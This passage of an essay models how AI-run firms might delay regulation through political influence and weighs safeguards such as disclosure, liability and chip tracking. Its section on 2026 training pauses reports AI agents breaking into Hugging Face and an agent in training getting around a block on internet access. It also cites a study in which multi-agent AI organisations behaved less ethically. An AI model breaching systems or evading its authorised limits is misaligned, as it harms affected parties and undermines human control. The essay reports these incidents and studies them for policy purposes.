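|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 28 years | 11.6 years |
| 0.10 | 11% | 14 years | 12.5 years |
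| 0.13 | 14% | 10.8 years | 14 years |
| 0.14 | 15% | just over 10 years | 16 years |
| 0.15 | 16% | 9.4 years | never |
| 1.00 | 172% | 1.4 years | never |

As growth increases, the lag hardly changes at first, but after a small further increase, a correction that would have taken 16 years never happens. Anthropic's thirteenfold growth corresponds to a *g* of about 2.6. If its political influence grew at that rate, only corrections that needed less than about six and a half months would succeed.

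The model must be wrong somewhere, because many young industries have grown faster than about 15% a year for a decade or more without escaping the law. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, the year before its defeats in court.

The model's assumption that delay grows as fast as revenue is probably wrong, since political spending seems to have diminishing returns. If the added delay grew only with the square root of revenue, the firm would have to grow by about 32% a year to escape correction. This change doesn't fix the model, because Meta grew faster than that for much of its history, and Anthropic would still escape correction.

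The more important mistake is letting *d* grow without limit. Some obstacles to a company's influence don't shrink as it gets richer. A judge may rule against it, and a legislator may fear voters more than the company's advertisements. If *d* can't rise above 0.5, the lag at most doubles, to 20 years, and even at *g* = 1 the correction arrives after about 19 years. If the limit is 0.9, the lag can approach 100 years. The danger depends much more on how high *d* can go than on how fast the firm grows, and we can't tell the limit from the historical cases.

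Doubling the delay before correction can far more than double the harm. If sales and harm both grow by 15% a year, a product does about five times as much harm in 20 years as in 10. A correction after 20 years might be too late to matter, even if correcting the firm was always possible.

Growth may also stop for reasons unrelated to politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work, points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing, and if its growth fell short, it might have little money left for politics.

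### Backlash, rivals and owners

A firm that grows quickly also attracts attention. In the 2026 elections, the AI industry's super PACs gave politicians a reason to attack the industry, and a firm that threatened more jobs might provoke a stronger reaction. If opposition grows along with the firm, *d* could level off or fall.

Public anger still has to become law, and 41 senators or a president can prevent that. A well-advised firm could also avoid unpopular advertisements and spend its money on lawsuits and quiet lobbying. Backlash is still probably the main reason to expect a limit on *d*, but that limit could be high in a country where legislation is easy to block.

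Other companies may have opposing interests. General Motors helped end leaded gasoline, and Anthropic has funded opponents of a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president. An AI-run firm would probably have rivals that wanted it regulated, and customers and suppliers that could gain from its correction.

But many of these companies have a stake in each other's success. Anthropic buys computing from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, which compete with it in AI, and some of its large suppliers own its shares or will after it goes public. These companies might fight over rules that favour one of them but unite against a rule that would shrink the whole market. Competition could also speed up the automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't. If the automated firms all rented their decision-making from the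 same three or four AI companies, they might be less independent of one another than they looked.

Human owners are another restraint, since courts can fine them and, in serious cases, imprison executives. An owner who could lose everything has a reason to switch off a reckless AI manager. This would help most with obvious crimes, such as false invoices, and less with legal political spending that increases profits, because owners would usually want that spending to continue. Cigarette companies, for example, had human owners and executives throughout the years they lobbied against regulation.

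People leaked information from Brown & Williamson and later from Facebook. An AI-run firm would have few employees who could do the same, but its agents would do most of their work in writing. MiniCorp's simulator records every message and decision, along with the information available at the time. If the law required real firms to keep such records, a court could see how an AI-run firm had decided to delay a rule, in more detail than the tobacco archives offered.

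Owners may also find an organisation of agents harder to predict than a single agent. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tested a simulated consultancy in which AI managers, specialists and interns emailed one another about business problems such as cutting costs. The teams did the work better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Another language model graded both the work and the ethics, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a firm could behave badly even if its owners had tested each agent separately.

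Some future AI systems might have no owner, which could leave the people they harm with nobody to sue. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers systems that could earn enough to pay for their own operation without human involvement. Technical gaps remain before such systems are possible, and the record of AI-run shops suggests that earning enough money is one of them.

### The training pauses of 2026

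AI companies have sometimes corrected themselves within weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said on August 31 that it too had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

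The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused work again after an agent in training got around a block on internet access on September 20. The pause covered other training and tool use for the company's most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in tests.

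Correction does not always take years. In this case, about five weeks passed between the break-in and the August announcement. In the model with growing delay, a correction that needs only five weeks happens almost on time, even at Anthropic's growth rate.

Other harms may not lead to such a quick response. Hugging Face could identify the attack within days, and OpenAI could trace it to its own agents. Lead in gasoline harmed children who never knew it, and no company had a similar incident to explain. The September incident also showed that the first pause hadn't solved the problem. And people at OpenAI chose to stop, partly because its own systems had become difficult to control. In an AI-run firm, the systems that needed stopping might be making that decision.

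### Safeguards and what they would cost

Governments could require firms to disclose how much they let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Barnett would have developers report dangerous capabilities and accidents, and would protect employees who speak out. He also suggests outside audits or permanent inspectors, like those at American nuclear power plants. Reports and audits cost money, and detailed ones could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A firm could also keep a manager who approves whatever the AI proposes, then report every decision as human. Disclosure would still help governments set the other rules, because they can't regulate AI-run firms without knowing which firms those are.

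Limits on political spending would address the loop more directly, but the United States could hardly adopt them because its courts have treated a company's independent election spending as protected speech since 2010. Limits would also restrain companies that campaign for stricter rules. And if AI cut the cost of political persuasion to a tenth, a $10 million limit would allow as much persuasion as $100 million buys now.

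Restricting how AI persuades voters might work better than limiting political spending. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's advantage by making it write as slowly and briefly as a person. A law could require the same of political chatbots, though it would be hard to enforce and would also slow useful answers to voters' questions. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems less promising, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that it did not make them less persuasive.

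Stricter liability would make owners pay for what their AI systems do. Penalties have more effect when they grow with the number of violations, as the Taiwanese and New Mexican cases against Meta showed. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents strain rules that assume a person stands between an AI system and its effects. A firm could also put its agents in a subsidiary with few assets, leaving victims with little to collect. Requiring insurance would help, but it would make small firms harder to start, and insurers have little experience on which to base prices. Heavy liability might also keep useful products off the market.

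Taxing AI firms and sharing out the money would protect people who lose their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues see a risk that citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work. This would shift power from citizens to the government. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Barnett mainly recommends that governments act before dependence grows. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and develop ways to check what the chips are doing. He says these steps would have relatively small drawbacks and would only preserve the option of stopping AI development later. Some of the drawbacks may be larger than he suggests. He proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing from large data centres instead. That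 would make chips easier to monitor, but it would also give more customers and power to some of the companies that governments might one day need to restrain.

Early rules would also have the advantage of being the status quo. A legislature could pass a rule now that took effect only if, for example, AI systems controlled a certain share of a large firm's spending. The firm would then have to win a vote to escape the rule, instead of just blocking one. The threshold would be hard to choose. Barnett himself says there are no reliable signs of an approaching point of no return, so a legislature could easily set the threshold too low and restrict harmless firms, or too high and act too late.
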